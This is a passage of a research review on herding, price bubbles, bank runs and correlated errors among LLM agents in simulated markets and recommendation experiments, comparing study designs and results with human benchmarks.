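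Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible counts, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. In the LLM populations under strong influence, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, with no improvement on average. Hashemi and colleagues note that correction might still occur over longer runs.

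More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between capability and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation fell just short of conventional significance. Models without reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. The reasoning models also had much higher capability scores on average, so the effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate. Neither fully explains the differences between models. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 are both reasoning models with a capability score of 19, yet under strong influence GPT-5 nano diverged more than at least one non-reasoning model and DeepSeek-R1 diverged less than all of them.

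The ratios of nine and four are only a rough comparison between LLMs and people, because the experiments differed. People heard music and downloaded it, while LLMs read lyrics and recommended them. People chose how many songs to try, but every LLM agent had to pick exactly four. Under weak influence, people saw the songs in a grid and LLMs saw a list. For these reasons, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark. They also found that people strongly favoured songs near the top of a list, whereas most LLMs did not. Under strong influence, people may therefore have responded partly to position, in which case the comparison understates how much more the LLMs responded to popularity.

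LLM agents' more uniform tastes may also contribute to the gap. In the random-field model described earlier, a more varied population needs stronger imitation to tip. Even with personas, LLM agents concentrated their independent recommendations on fewer songs than people did. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.45 for LLMs and 0.19 for people. An LLM population could therefore move further than a human one even if each agent reacted to the counts no more strongly than a person would.

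### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences between models are unlikely to explain why the results differ. Older, less capable models herded more in the song experiment. The trading experiment used models older than most in the song experiment, so if age mattered most, the traders should have herded heavily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had also followed majorities in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, but neither herded in the trading experiment with its original colours. The difference must therefore lie mainly in the task.

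The most obvious difference between the tasks is that popularity raises the price of an asset but not of a song. Yet the LLM traders did not herd even when the asset's price was fixed, although herding would have been profitable in 38% of decisions. The adjusting price therefore cannot explain why they didn't herd. It did lead some of them to trade against the majority, because they compared the new price with a valuation they had not updated.

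Payoffs can still change how LLMs respond to one another. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) measured, in six games, how far agents moved towards the choices of peers they could observe. They moved towards their peers in five games, most strongly in the stag hunt, where players do best by agreeing. They moved away in the sixth, which rewards players for avoiding one another. An LLM trader that understood that buying with the crowd means paying more might also move away from its peers, but the traders' explanations show little sign of such reasoning.

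Private information is a more plausible explanation. A trader received a signal with a stated accuracy of 70%, from which it could calculate a value in one step. Apart from the counts, an agent picking its four songs had only titles to go on, so the counts were often its most informative evidence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which LLMs conformed more when they were less certain of the answer.

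Hashemi and colleagues also ran a version in which agents picked 12 songs instead of four, and divergence and unpredictability fell. This fits the explanation, because agents read more lyrics before recommending anything. But picking more songs would also spread recommendations more evenly, even if agents paid as much attention to the counts as before.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, set private information against a crowd's choice in invented financial scenarios. Their four models included GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which also took part in the song experiment. Without special prompting, LLMs herded somewhat less than people, who follow the crowd 65–75% of the time in cascade experiments. With a persona that valued collective wisdom, the LLMs followed the crowd 90% of the time. GPT-4o mini followed the counts closely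 when it recommended songs, so these results support the view that private information restrains herding. They also show that LLMs can still herd in a financial setting with a private signal.

Agents recommending songs may also have taken a song's many recommendations as a sign that it was good, which would be reasonable. Popularity came up in every one of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning logs, whereas traders considered earlier trades or the market trend in only 10–24% of their explanations. Traders could make the same inference from purchases, but they would have to work out for themselves that a purchase reveals the buyer's good signal.

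*Fin-Bias* (2026) tested a quality cue in a financial task. LLMs rated stocks from analysts' reports, with the analyst's own rating either left in or removed. Without the rating, proprietary models such as GPT-5 agreed with the analyst about 85–90% of the time, because the text of a report points towards its rating. When the rating was visible, agreement rose for nearly all models, in many cases above 90%. So LLMs can follow another party's judgment even when they have detailed information of their own. However, they may defer more readily to an expert such as an analyst than to other LLMs.

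LLMs seem to be poor at inferring what others know from how those others act. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had LLMs repeat human experiments in operations management. At least one model reproduced all the original findings in every experiment except one, in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product that comes with a delivery delay. Uninformed consumers have to learn from the choices of informed ones. But some models chose wrongly even when they were informed and the right choice followed directly from the payoffs, which gave the others misleading signals.

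A program can do this inference for the LLM. Jain and Krishnamurthy, in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024), studied agents that combine an LLM with a separate Bayesian calculation that makes the decision. They proved that such agents fall into a cascade once public belief is strong enough. A trading firm that corrected the mistake in Hansen and Lee's agents could therefore bring herding back.

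The experiments also differed in how they showed earlier choices. Agents choosing songs saw a current total beside every title, while the traders saw a list of past trades. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which LLMs followed a printed count of their peers' answers. When the agents had to gather opinions from a round-table discussion instead, herding fell sharply and in some versions disappeared. The researchers suggest that a printed count makes it easy for a model to recognize a classic conformity experiment and respond as the experimenter seems to want. Such recognition could also have affected the traders, whose instructions said they were in a laboratory experiment at University College London.

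The most plausible explanation is therefore that the agents choosing songs had a visible, easily understood sign of quality and knew little else, while the trading agents had a clear private signal and had to work out what other trades meant. Both situations can arise in a real market. An LLM that screens thousands of stocks by name and trading volume before reading about a few is in much the same position as the agents choosing songs. Once it has a valuation for one stock, it is closer to the trading agents, provided it trusts that valuation.

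As far as published work shows, no single LLM experiment has varied these features one at a time. The human experiment in *Detection of phase transition in generalized Pólya urn in information cascade experiment* (2015) could be adapted to do so. Participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from, after seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each urn, and the researchers varied how reliable a clue the ball was. With LLMs, experimenters could also replace the counts with a list of choices, and compare a fixed price with one that adjusts. If weak private information explains the song results, herding should grow as the clue's accuracy falls from 90% towards 50%, however the earlier choices are shown. If presentation explains them, showing a count should produce herding even when the clue is 70% accurate.

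The test would not need large populations. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. By measuring a single agent's responses, the researchers could predict whether a post would spread through a network and how many initial sharers it needed. The predictions worked only if the measurement included both the number of accounts the agent followed and the number that had shared the post. Predictions based only on the fraction that had shared, or on responses measured in one large group, failed. The spread also depended on the post, so responses measured with one kind of content may not apply to another.

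## Simulated markets in which LLM traders move the price

In Hansen and Lee's trading experiment, a formula set the price and agents took turns trading against it. In most real markets, traders' own orders set the price, and everyone then reacts to it. Researchers have built small markets in which LLM agents set the price and react to it in this way. Some of these markets produced very large bubbles, and others produced hardly any.

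### How a price connects traders who never meet

In some market versions of Kirman's model, traders switch between two styles. Fundamentalists pull the price back towards the asset's value (negative feedback), and trend-followers push it further in the direction it was already moving (positive feedback). *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard simulated trader that combines both styles. It forecasts the asset's return as a weighted average of the return that would bring the price back to fair value, the recent rate of price growth, and random noise.

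LLM traders can move the price toward its correct value or away from it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where net buying moved the price, replacing random traders with LLM agents kept the price closer to its correct value. In several of the laboratory markets described below, LLM agents drove the price further from its correct value.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulates 20,000 small trend-following investors. Each is more likely to buy the more the price has risen over the past five days, and after a 10% rise, about 64% of them buy. Their average position is tanh(3R), where R is the five-day log return. This is the Ising-type response curve of the Curie-Weiss model, with the return in place of the average position.

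Now suppose the agents' orders also cause the return. If an average position of m moves the price by λm, and agents respond to a return R with an average position of tanh(bR), their next average position is tanh(bλm). This is the Curie-Weiss rule with a majority force of β = bλ. An imbalance grows once bλ exceeds 1, even though no agent sees another's choice. The same traders could herd in a thin market, where orders move the price a lot, and stay balanced in a deep one. With b = 3, as in the example, λ would have to exceed a third, so unanimous buying would have to raise the price by about 40% for herding to start.

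Suppose the agents weigh the trend against the gap between price and fair value. If the pull towards fair value is moderate, a small imbalance still grows when bλ exceeds 1, because the gap is small at first. The gap widens as the herd keeps buying, until it outweighs the trend. The price then starts to fall, and the trend-followers push it down further. The market therefore has booms and busts instead of the lasting majority found in the Curie-Weiss model.

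Simulations with rule-based traders show how the two forces compete in an order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. I* (2026) varies the share of trend-followers and the strength of their response. At zero strength, trend-followers buy or sell at random, which gives a baseline without imitation. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026) measures how often the book is one-sided, with no offers to buy or no offers to sell. This almost never happens in a calm market, but it happens about 34% of the time when trend-following is strong, even though other traders keep placing orders around the asset's value.

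### Markets with a known fair value

Most LLM markets borrow designs that economists developed to study bubbles among human subjects. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave each agent 100 units of cash and four shares. Every period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earned 0.7 in interest each period, the same as the average dividend.

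Each period, the agents submit orders with price limits, and the program sets the price at which the most shares trade. Agents see past prices and trading volumes but not one another's orders. They also forecast prices, earn a small bonus for accuracy, and can write notes to themselves for later periods.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. They measured mispricing as the mean squared difference between the price and 14. Its square root gives a typical gap of 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 2.4 for Mistral Large and 4.2 for Grok-2. The gap was 21 for the average price across 19 human markets. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap of the six models, 5.1, though the paper's summary of the model's prices implies less than 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro's agents instead sold the share down, at one point to 7, and the price recovered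 as the buyback approached.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed the six models, with four agents of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a clear bubble, though smaller than is typical with people. They concluded that LLMs are mostly "textbook-rational" traders and poor stand-ins for human ones.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same market with 14 models and 20 periods, but reached a different conclusion. Averaged over all models and runs, the price rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back. Results varied widely by model, with a typical gap below 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B but above 10 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In mixed markets, with 12 agents from each of two models, the agents running the steadier model sometimes dampened the bubble and sometimes joined it.

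Ouyang and Sui traced the bubbles to trend-chasing. When the price had risen by 10% in the latest period, agents expected a return over the next ten periods that was 4–6 percentage points higher than otherwise, and agents that expected higher returns were more likely to buy. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next period, which in turn raised expected returns. Agents whose shares had gained value were 4–5 percentage points more likely to sell, but this tendency was weaker than the trend-chasing.

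The agents' written plans also suggest that they influence one another through the price. Ouyang and Sui had another LLM score the plans from 0 to 1 for each of 20 kinds of reasoning. Momentum reasoning scored 0.18 higher in periods when the price was above 14 than in other periods, and plans to resell an overpriced share scored 0.2 higher. Scores for reasoning about following other traders differed by at most 0.014.

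Changing the prompts had similar effects. Telling every agent to chase momentum raised the outcome measure, which appears to be the average price, from 17.0 to 22.3, while telling every agent to herd raised it only to 17.1. LLM traders may therefore follow one another just by reacting to the price, even if they have no inclination to copy each other.

### A market made of forecasts

In *Machine Spirits*, the six agents place no orders. The program computes the current price from F, the average of their forecasts of the next one:

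p = (F + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. Fair value is 60. Subtracting 60 from both sides gives p − 60 = (F − 60)/1.05, so a forecast 10 above fair value produces a price 9.5 above it. If agents simply repeated the last price they had seen, any bubble would shrink by about 5% a period. A bubble grows only if their forecasts widen the gap by more than 5%. As in the Curie-Weiss model, agents have to exaggerate what they see, and merely matching it is not enough.

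Agents earn money for accurate forecasts and nothing for a forecast that is off by more than 7. They know the average dividend and the interest rate, but not the price formula, the number of other agents or what the others predict. The program caps forecasts at 1,000, which caps the price at 955, or 16 times fair value.

*Machine Spirits* defines a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three of the 50 periods. Five of six earlier human groups produced a bubble by this definition. Among the 15 models tested, groups of o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think produced one in every run, Qwen3-32B groups did so in 40% of runs, and groups of the other ten models never did. Groups of GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60.

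The researchers suggest that only models of middling ability produce bubbles, because weak models do not extrapolate aggressively enough and the strongest calculate that the asset is worth 60. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning, which supports the explanation for weak models. Reasoning therefore does not always restrain herding, although the song experiment might suggest that it does.

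The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six had produced bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies, yet about half of the mixed runs had a bubble. In 12% of runs, a bubble followed 25 fairly calm periods. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 655. It went well above that, so at least one of them must have changed its forecasts in response to the others.

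A further experiment isolated this change by placing one Gemini 3 Flash agent in a group with five Qwen3-14B agents. In a group of its own copies, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast exactly 60. Among the Qwen agents, it started at 60 but began to follow the trend when the price moved away. Its instructions were the same in both groups, and only the other agents' behaviour differed. It could observe that behaviour only through the price, so this is good evidence of indirect imitation.

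Following the trend was also profitable, because an agent that forecasts 60 while the price is 500 earns nothing. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the other agents would forecast, and earned 536 per period on average, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. Its presence made bubbles form and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini also switched to trend-following, but more cautiously, and bubbles took about nine periods to form, compared with seven in markets with six Qwen agents.

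Memory may explain some of the calm in groups of stronger models. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini recognized the 2008 human experiment behind the design, and Gemini sometimes cited the price formula without having been given it. The researchers argue that this knowledge does not drive their main results, because no model knew how high the bubbles had gone. But a model that remembers the set-up could still find the asset's value of 60 more easily than it would find the value of an unfamiliar asset.

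### Why the three studies disagree

The table compares the designs.

| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | *Machine Spirits* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per market | 20, or 24 if mixed | 20, or 24 if mixed | 6 |
| Periods | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| What sets the price | Orders | Orders | Average forecast |
| Main source of earnings | Trading | Trading | Accurate forecasts |
| Fair value | 14 | 14 | 60 |
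| Guaranteed final price | 14 | 14 | None |
| What counts as a bubble | No fixed threshold | Any price above 14 | Five times fair value for three periods |

The studies disagree partly because they describe overpricing differently. GPT-4o mini, the only model tested in both Ouyang and Sui's study and *Machine Spirits*, overpriced the asset in both. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the typical gap between its price and fair value was about 74% of fair value, which they call severe. In *Machine Spirits*, its price peaked 58% above fair value on average, which the paper does not count as a bubble. Even the largest typical gap in Ouyang and Sui's markets was only half of what Henning and colleagues measured for people.

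The payoffs explain why the largest bubbles appeared in *Machine Spirits*. An agent there loses nothing by forecasting 900 if everyone else does too, but it would lose its earnings by forecasting 60. In the other two designs, an agent that pays 30 for a share will lose money unless it can resell the share before the buyback at 14. Agents in those markets also have limited cash, whereas forecasting requires no cash.

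Payoffs cannot explain why Henning and colleagues found much less mispricing than Ouyang and Sui with the same models. The typical gap between price and value was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o in Henning and colleagues' markets, compared with 4.3 and 5.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. Ouyang and Sui's prompt even states that the share is always worth exactly 14, which should have reduced mispricing. However, the prompt shows only the last three periods, which may draw attention to the latest price move. It also sets no upper limit on order prices, while Henning and colleagues kept them within a set range of the last price (20% either way in the human version). Neither paper tests these explanations. Henning and colleagues could also have missed occasional bubbles, because they ran only three markets per model.

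How prone a model is to bubbles therefore also depends on the market's design, so a calm result in one design is weak evidence of calm in another. The trading models in both order-based studies are also from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models in *Machine Spirits* were steadier when grouped with copies of themselves, but they did not stay steady in the mixed runs, where they traded with trend-followers.

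### Markets where agents also see one another

In *TwinMarket* (2025), 100 GPT-4o agents with different personas trade ten stock indexes over five simulated months. They also read news and exchange views on a social network. According to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), the simulation reproduces fat tails, volatility clustering and boom-bust cycles, and rumours or trusted sources can shift market-wide sentiment.

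These results provide little evidence about herding without news. A wave of buying in *TwinMarket* could come from imitation, from a news item that all the agents read, or from the model they share. Rerunning the same months without the social network would help separate these causes. The simulation also stops early if a price moves beyond set limits, which could cut short the strongest episodes of herding.

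Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) has LLM agents trade in a continuous double auction, where a trade happens as soon as a new order matches one already in the order book. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* observes that such simulations, including *TwinMarket*, usually assign each agent a fixed trading style at the start, either fundamental (studying company accounts) or technical (studying price patterns). This means the researcher decides how much negative and positive feedback the market contains, and the simulation cannot show whether agents would drift towards one style on their own.

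Hashimoto and colleagues come closer to showing traders a count. They replaced some of 1,000 rule-based traders with agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, which choose only whether to buy or sell. The prompt includes the volume of buy orders in the book minus the volume of sell orders, divided by their total. This is the average of the waiting orders, weighted by size, if a buy counts as +1 and a sell as −1. They found no systematic imbalance between the LLM agents' buying and selling. This is evidence against a permanent lean to one side, but herds that alternate between buying and selling, as in Kirman's model, would also balance out over a long run. The asset's value also changes at random during the simulation, so the market is not free of news.

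The style-switching experiment in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* comes closest to Kirman's mechanism, because its agents keep a style for ten trading days and then decide whether to change it. Its 32 agents traded five American stocks through 2024. At each review, the program showed each agent how popular each style was, what the agent had earned, and what the other style would have earned.

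Each time an agent switched styles, the researchers recorded the share of agents already using the new style. They averaged these shares for each agent, then compared the averages of the 16 agents prompted to herd with those of the other 16. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen agent from the first group has a higher average than one from the second, counting ties as half, so 50% means no difference.

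| Agents | Chance of a higher score if prompted to herd | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 55% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54% | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini, no such prompts, random groups | 54% | 0.35 |
| Rule-based traders | 81% | 0.002 |

Only Qwen's agents responded significantly to the prompt. For the other three models, the prompt made no more difference than dividing agents into groups at random. The result for rule-based traders shows that the method can detect herding when it is strong. The Qwen result is weak evidence, because there is about a 19% chance that at least one of four models would reach p = 0.05 by luck.

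However, the comparison tests the effect of the prompt, not imitation. Both groups saw how popular each style was, so agents in both could have followed the majority equally without the scores showing it. Hiding the counts from half of the agents would test imitation directly. The score also ignores how often agents stayed put, which is needed to fit Kirman's model. With 32 agents and about 25 reviews, each LLM made about 800 decisions to stay or switch. Relating those decisions to the popularity of the other style would give the missing estimates of ε and r for LLM agents.

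The simulation used actual stock prices from 2024, which the agents' trades could not move. A style's popularity therefore could not affect its profitability, so price feedback played no part in this result.

### Bank runs with no outside shock

Agents can also affect one another through their payoffs. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) studies this effect in a set of experiments called FRAIL. In one, 15 depositors, all running on the same model, decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. They cannot communicate, but they see the bank's cash, assets and remaining deposits as of the previous round, and the fraction of deposits that others withdrew. Each agent states a probability of withdrawing, and the program draws its choice using that probability.

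The bank can pay all depositors if they wait. It holds 1.125 units of cash and 15.075 units of long-term assets against deposits of 15. Each long-term unit pays 1.131 at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells early. A depositor gets 1 by withdrawing and 1.114 by staying to the end, provided the bank survives.

Withdrawals weaken the bank. Once its cash is gone, it has to sell 1.18 units of assets to pay out one unit. Those assets would have been worth 1.33 at the end, but the withdrawal cancels a debt of only 1.114, so each such withdrawal costs the remaining depositors about 0.22. On these figures, the bank becomes insolvent after depositors withdraw about 8.5 of the 15 units.

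If the bank fails at that point, each remaining depositor gets about 0.84. A depositor who stays gains 0.11 if the bank survives and loses 0.16 if it fails, so she does better to withdraw if she puts the chance of failure above about 40%. The others' withdrawals have changed what her own deposit is likely to pay, which can give her a reason to withdraw even if she isn't copying them and doesn't believe they know something she doesn't.

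Fu and colleagues ran five episodes for each of seven models from 2026. When the models had no way to make agreements, 77% of the bank-run episodes failed, as did 83% of episodes in a second experiment, debt rollover, in which eight creditors decide in turn whether to demand repayment or extend their loans. Nothing outside the group triggered these failures. In a crowdfunding experiment, where backers get a refund if the project doesn't start, only 23% of episodes failed.

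The table shows how many of the five episodes failed for each model, and how many failed when participants could form a coalition.

| Model | Bank run | Bank run with coalitions | Debt rollover | Debt rollover with coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
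| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| All models | 77% | 26% | 83% | 43% |

A depositor who joins a coalition cannot withdraw without giving notice, and members can vote to tell outsiders how much money they have committed. Coalitions cut bank-run failures from 77% of episodes to 26%, and all of the remaining failures involved the two GPT models. Some of the improvement comes directly from the restriction on withdrawals. But coalitions also kept the average withdrawal probability of uncommitted depositors near 20% per round, whereas without coalitions it rose towards 53%. Failures fell almost as much, to 29%, when the bank asked depositors for unpaid promises to stay, but only to 46% when it paid for those promises.

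The failure rates alone do not show that depositors reacted to one another. Money that leaves the bank never returns, so withdrawals accumulate even if depositors act independently. If every depositor withdrew with a constant 7% probability each round, regardless of the others, about 8.5 units would be gone after 12 rounds. The rise in the stated probabilities is better evidence of a reaction, but the prompt encouraged that reaction because it included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

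An experimenter could separate self-protection from imitation by fully insuring deposits, so that other people's withdrawals no longer affect what a depositor receives. Any remaining tendency to withdraw when others do would be imitation. The experimenter could also keep the bank's balance sheet the same and vary only the reported fraction of withdrawals. Fu and colleagues changed the bank's finances only to make it stronger or weaker. With higher asset returns and more cash, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 bank-run episodes.

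### Which markets became one-sided without news

Agents moved heavily to one side, with no news to react to, in *Machine Spirits*, in some of Ouyang and Sui's markets, in one of Henning and colleagues' three mixed markets and in most FRAIL bank runs. *Machine Spirits* has the strongest evidence that interaction caused this, because the same model behaved differently depending on the other agents in its market, and mixed markets with identical setups ended differently. None of these cases meets the strict test, in which agents choose between options of equal value. In *Machine Spirits*, agents gain by matching the others' forecasts, and in FRAIL, a depositor's best choice depends on how many others stay.

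None of these studies reports the distribution of the average position, which is what Kirman's model and the Ising-type models predict. In the order-based markets, holdings cannot show it. Twenty agents always own 80 shares between them, so the average holding is four shares in every period, however eager they are to buy. The imbalance appears only in their orders. Ouyang and Sui recorded the difference between bids and offers in each period, but used it only to predict price changes. Plotting how often each level of imbalance occurred would show whether the distribution has one peak near balance or two peaks away from it.

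The 50 mixed runs in *Machine Spirits* come nearest to such a distribution. About half had a bubble, and 30% stayed close to fair value with little movement. This could mean that the market has two fairly stable states, as an Ising-type model can, or that it moves back and forth between calm and turbulence. It is hard to tell from runs of 50 periods, and late and repeated bubbles suggest that neither state is permanent.

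The direction of these herds also fits the symmetric theories poorly. Without a shared bias, selling herds should be as common as buying herds, but nearly every large deviation was upward. The experimental designs favour upward deviations, since a price of 60 can fall by at most 60 but can rise by almost 900. *Machine Spirits* also told agents that early prices would probably lie between 0 and 100. If prices started near 50, the first move towards fair value would have been a rise, which trend-followers could then extend. Starting some runs well above fair value and others well below it would show how much the direction depends on the first price moves and how much on a bias the models share.

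## Agreement among agents that share a model but do not interact

Some of the one-sidedness in the simulated markets may not have come from imitation, because copies of one model can share a tendency to buy or sell before they see a price or another agent's choice. The effect on one-sidedness depends on the pairwise correlation between their choices, and in a large population even a small correlation has a large effect.

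### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose each of N agents makes a choice with variance σ², and any two choices have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N−1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term, (1−ρ)σ²/N, shrinks as the population grows, but the second, ρσ², does not depend on N, so the variance can never fall below it. The average of N independent agents would have a variance of σ²/N, so the average of N correlated agents varies as much as the average of N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. This effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/ρ.

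With ρ = 0.1, the average position of a million agents varies as much as that of 10 independent agents. If the agents buy and sell equally often in the long run, the standard deviation of their average position is 0.32, so a 66 to 34 split is not unusual. For a million independent agents, the standard deviation would be 0.001.

| Pairwise correlation | Effective number, 10 agents | Effective number, 100 agents | Effective number, 1,000,000 agents | Standard deviation of average position, 1,000,000 agents |
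|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.84 |

Two markets with the same correlation between agents' choices can have different worst days. The correlation is 0.1 if all agents make the same choice on one day in ten and choose independently on the others, so trading is usually close to balanced but occasionally unanimous. It is also 0.1 if the agents split 66 to 34 every day, with the majority side changing at random, but then the imbalance is never more than moderate.

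Decisions by copies of a model can be correlated even though each copy samples its answer independently. If a prompt gives BUY a probability of 0.6, knowing that one copy bought doesn't help predict what the next will do. The correlation appears over many days because the prompt, and with it the probability p of buying, changes for all copies at once. If buying and selling are equally common overall, the correlation between two copies' decisions is the average of (2p−1)². It is 0.64 if p is 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the other half, and 1 if the copies always agree.

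*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how the errors of copies of the same model are correlated, both on a single question and across questions. It collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that required a rough numerical estimate. On a given question, two copies' deviations from the model's average error were essentially uncorrelated. Across questions, their errors had a correlation of 0.91, because all copies of a model overestimated or underestimated the same quantities. With that correlation, thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents.

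Averaging thirty answers from copies of the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the copies had been independent and unbiased on every question. Letting the copies discuss their answers removed 93% of their disagreement but almost none of the error they shared. The models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, and ran without extended reasoning, so the exact figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

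### Correlated orders in a simulated market

Correlated trades can be useful. If a share worth 120 costs 100, traders who all buy it bring the price closer to its value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* therefore divides each order into a part proportional to the gap between value and price, and a remainder that reflects everything else, such as recent price trends, commentary or a shortage of cash.

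The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap, the price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, used a straight-line fit to remove the part explained by the gap, and correlated the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. They estimated that the variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and that averaging across models could not reduce it below 0.010, however many they combined. This implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, so averaging many of them reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

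The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. This was true whether capability was measured by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, or by ratings based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. Whether both models came from the same company made no significant difference.

Twenty-one pairs is a small sample, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in six of them. The evidence on companies is weaker still, because the paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them contain only three same-company pairs. The correlations may also partly reflect the straight-line fit, which leaves a similar remainder for every model if they all stop increasing their orders once the gap is large. Averaging five answers removes much of the random variation, so individual agents that each answer once would be less correlated.

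In the same researchers' market, LLM agents kept the price closer to the asset's value than random traders did. Each run lasted 100 rounds and used copies of one LLM. The asset's value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. With only LLM agents trading, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that traded more strongly on a given gap had smaller average gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded most cautiously.

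In another version, every agent read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. The average gap between price and value then grew with the share of LLM agents, reaching five to seven times the gap with random traders alone. Every order by an LLM agent had moved the price towards its value under neutral commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under the misleading commentary.

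The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. The researchers did not test giving each agent different commentary or mixing models. According to their theory, mixing models would not have helped, because every agent received the misleading comments regardless of its model. They add that the agents also started with identical portfolios, and so ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Giving agents different starting portfolios would remove that source of agreement without changing the model.

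### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Prediction markets, where traders bet on the answer to a question, depend on traders making different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The agents traded in turn on questions with two possible answers, and a formula adjusted the price after each trade. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents were no more accurate.

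Because these agents saw the price before they traded, some of the correlation could come from imitation. In a separate test without a market, the correlation between Llama agents was 0.59, so most of the correlation exists without any contact between agents. Across four models, the average correlation was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models.

A correlation of 0.40 would make ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, but only if each ran on a different model. With five agents on each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs share a model, and the average correlations give the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents. Begin and colleagues report about 2.3 for a mix of Llama and Qwen, which is higher than their average correlations imply.

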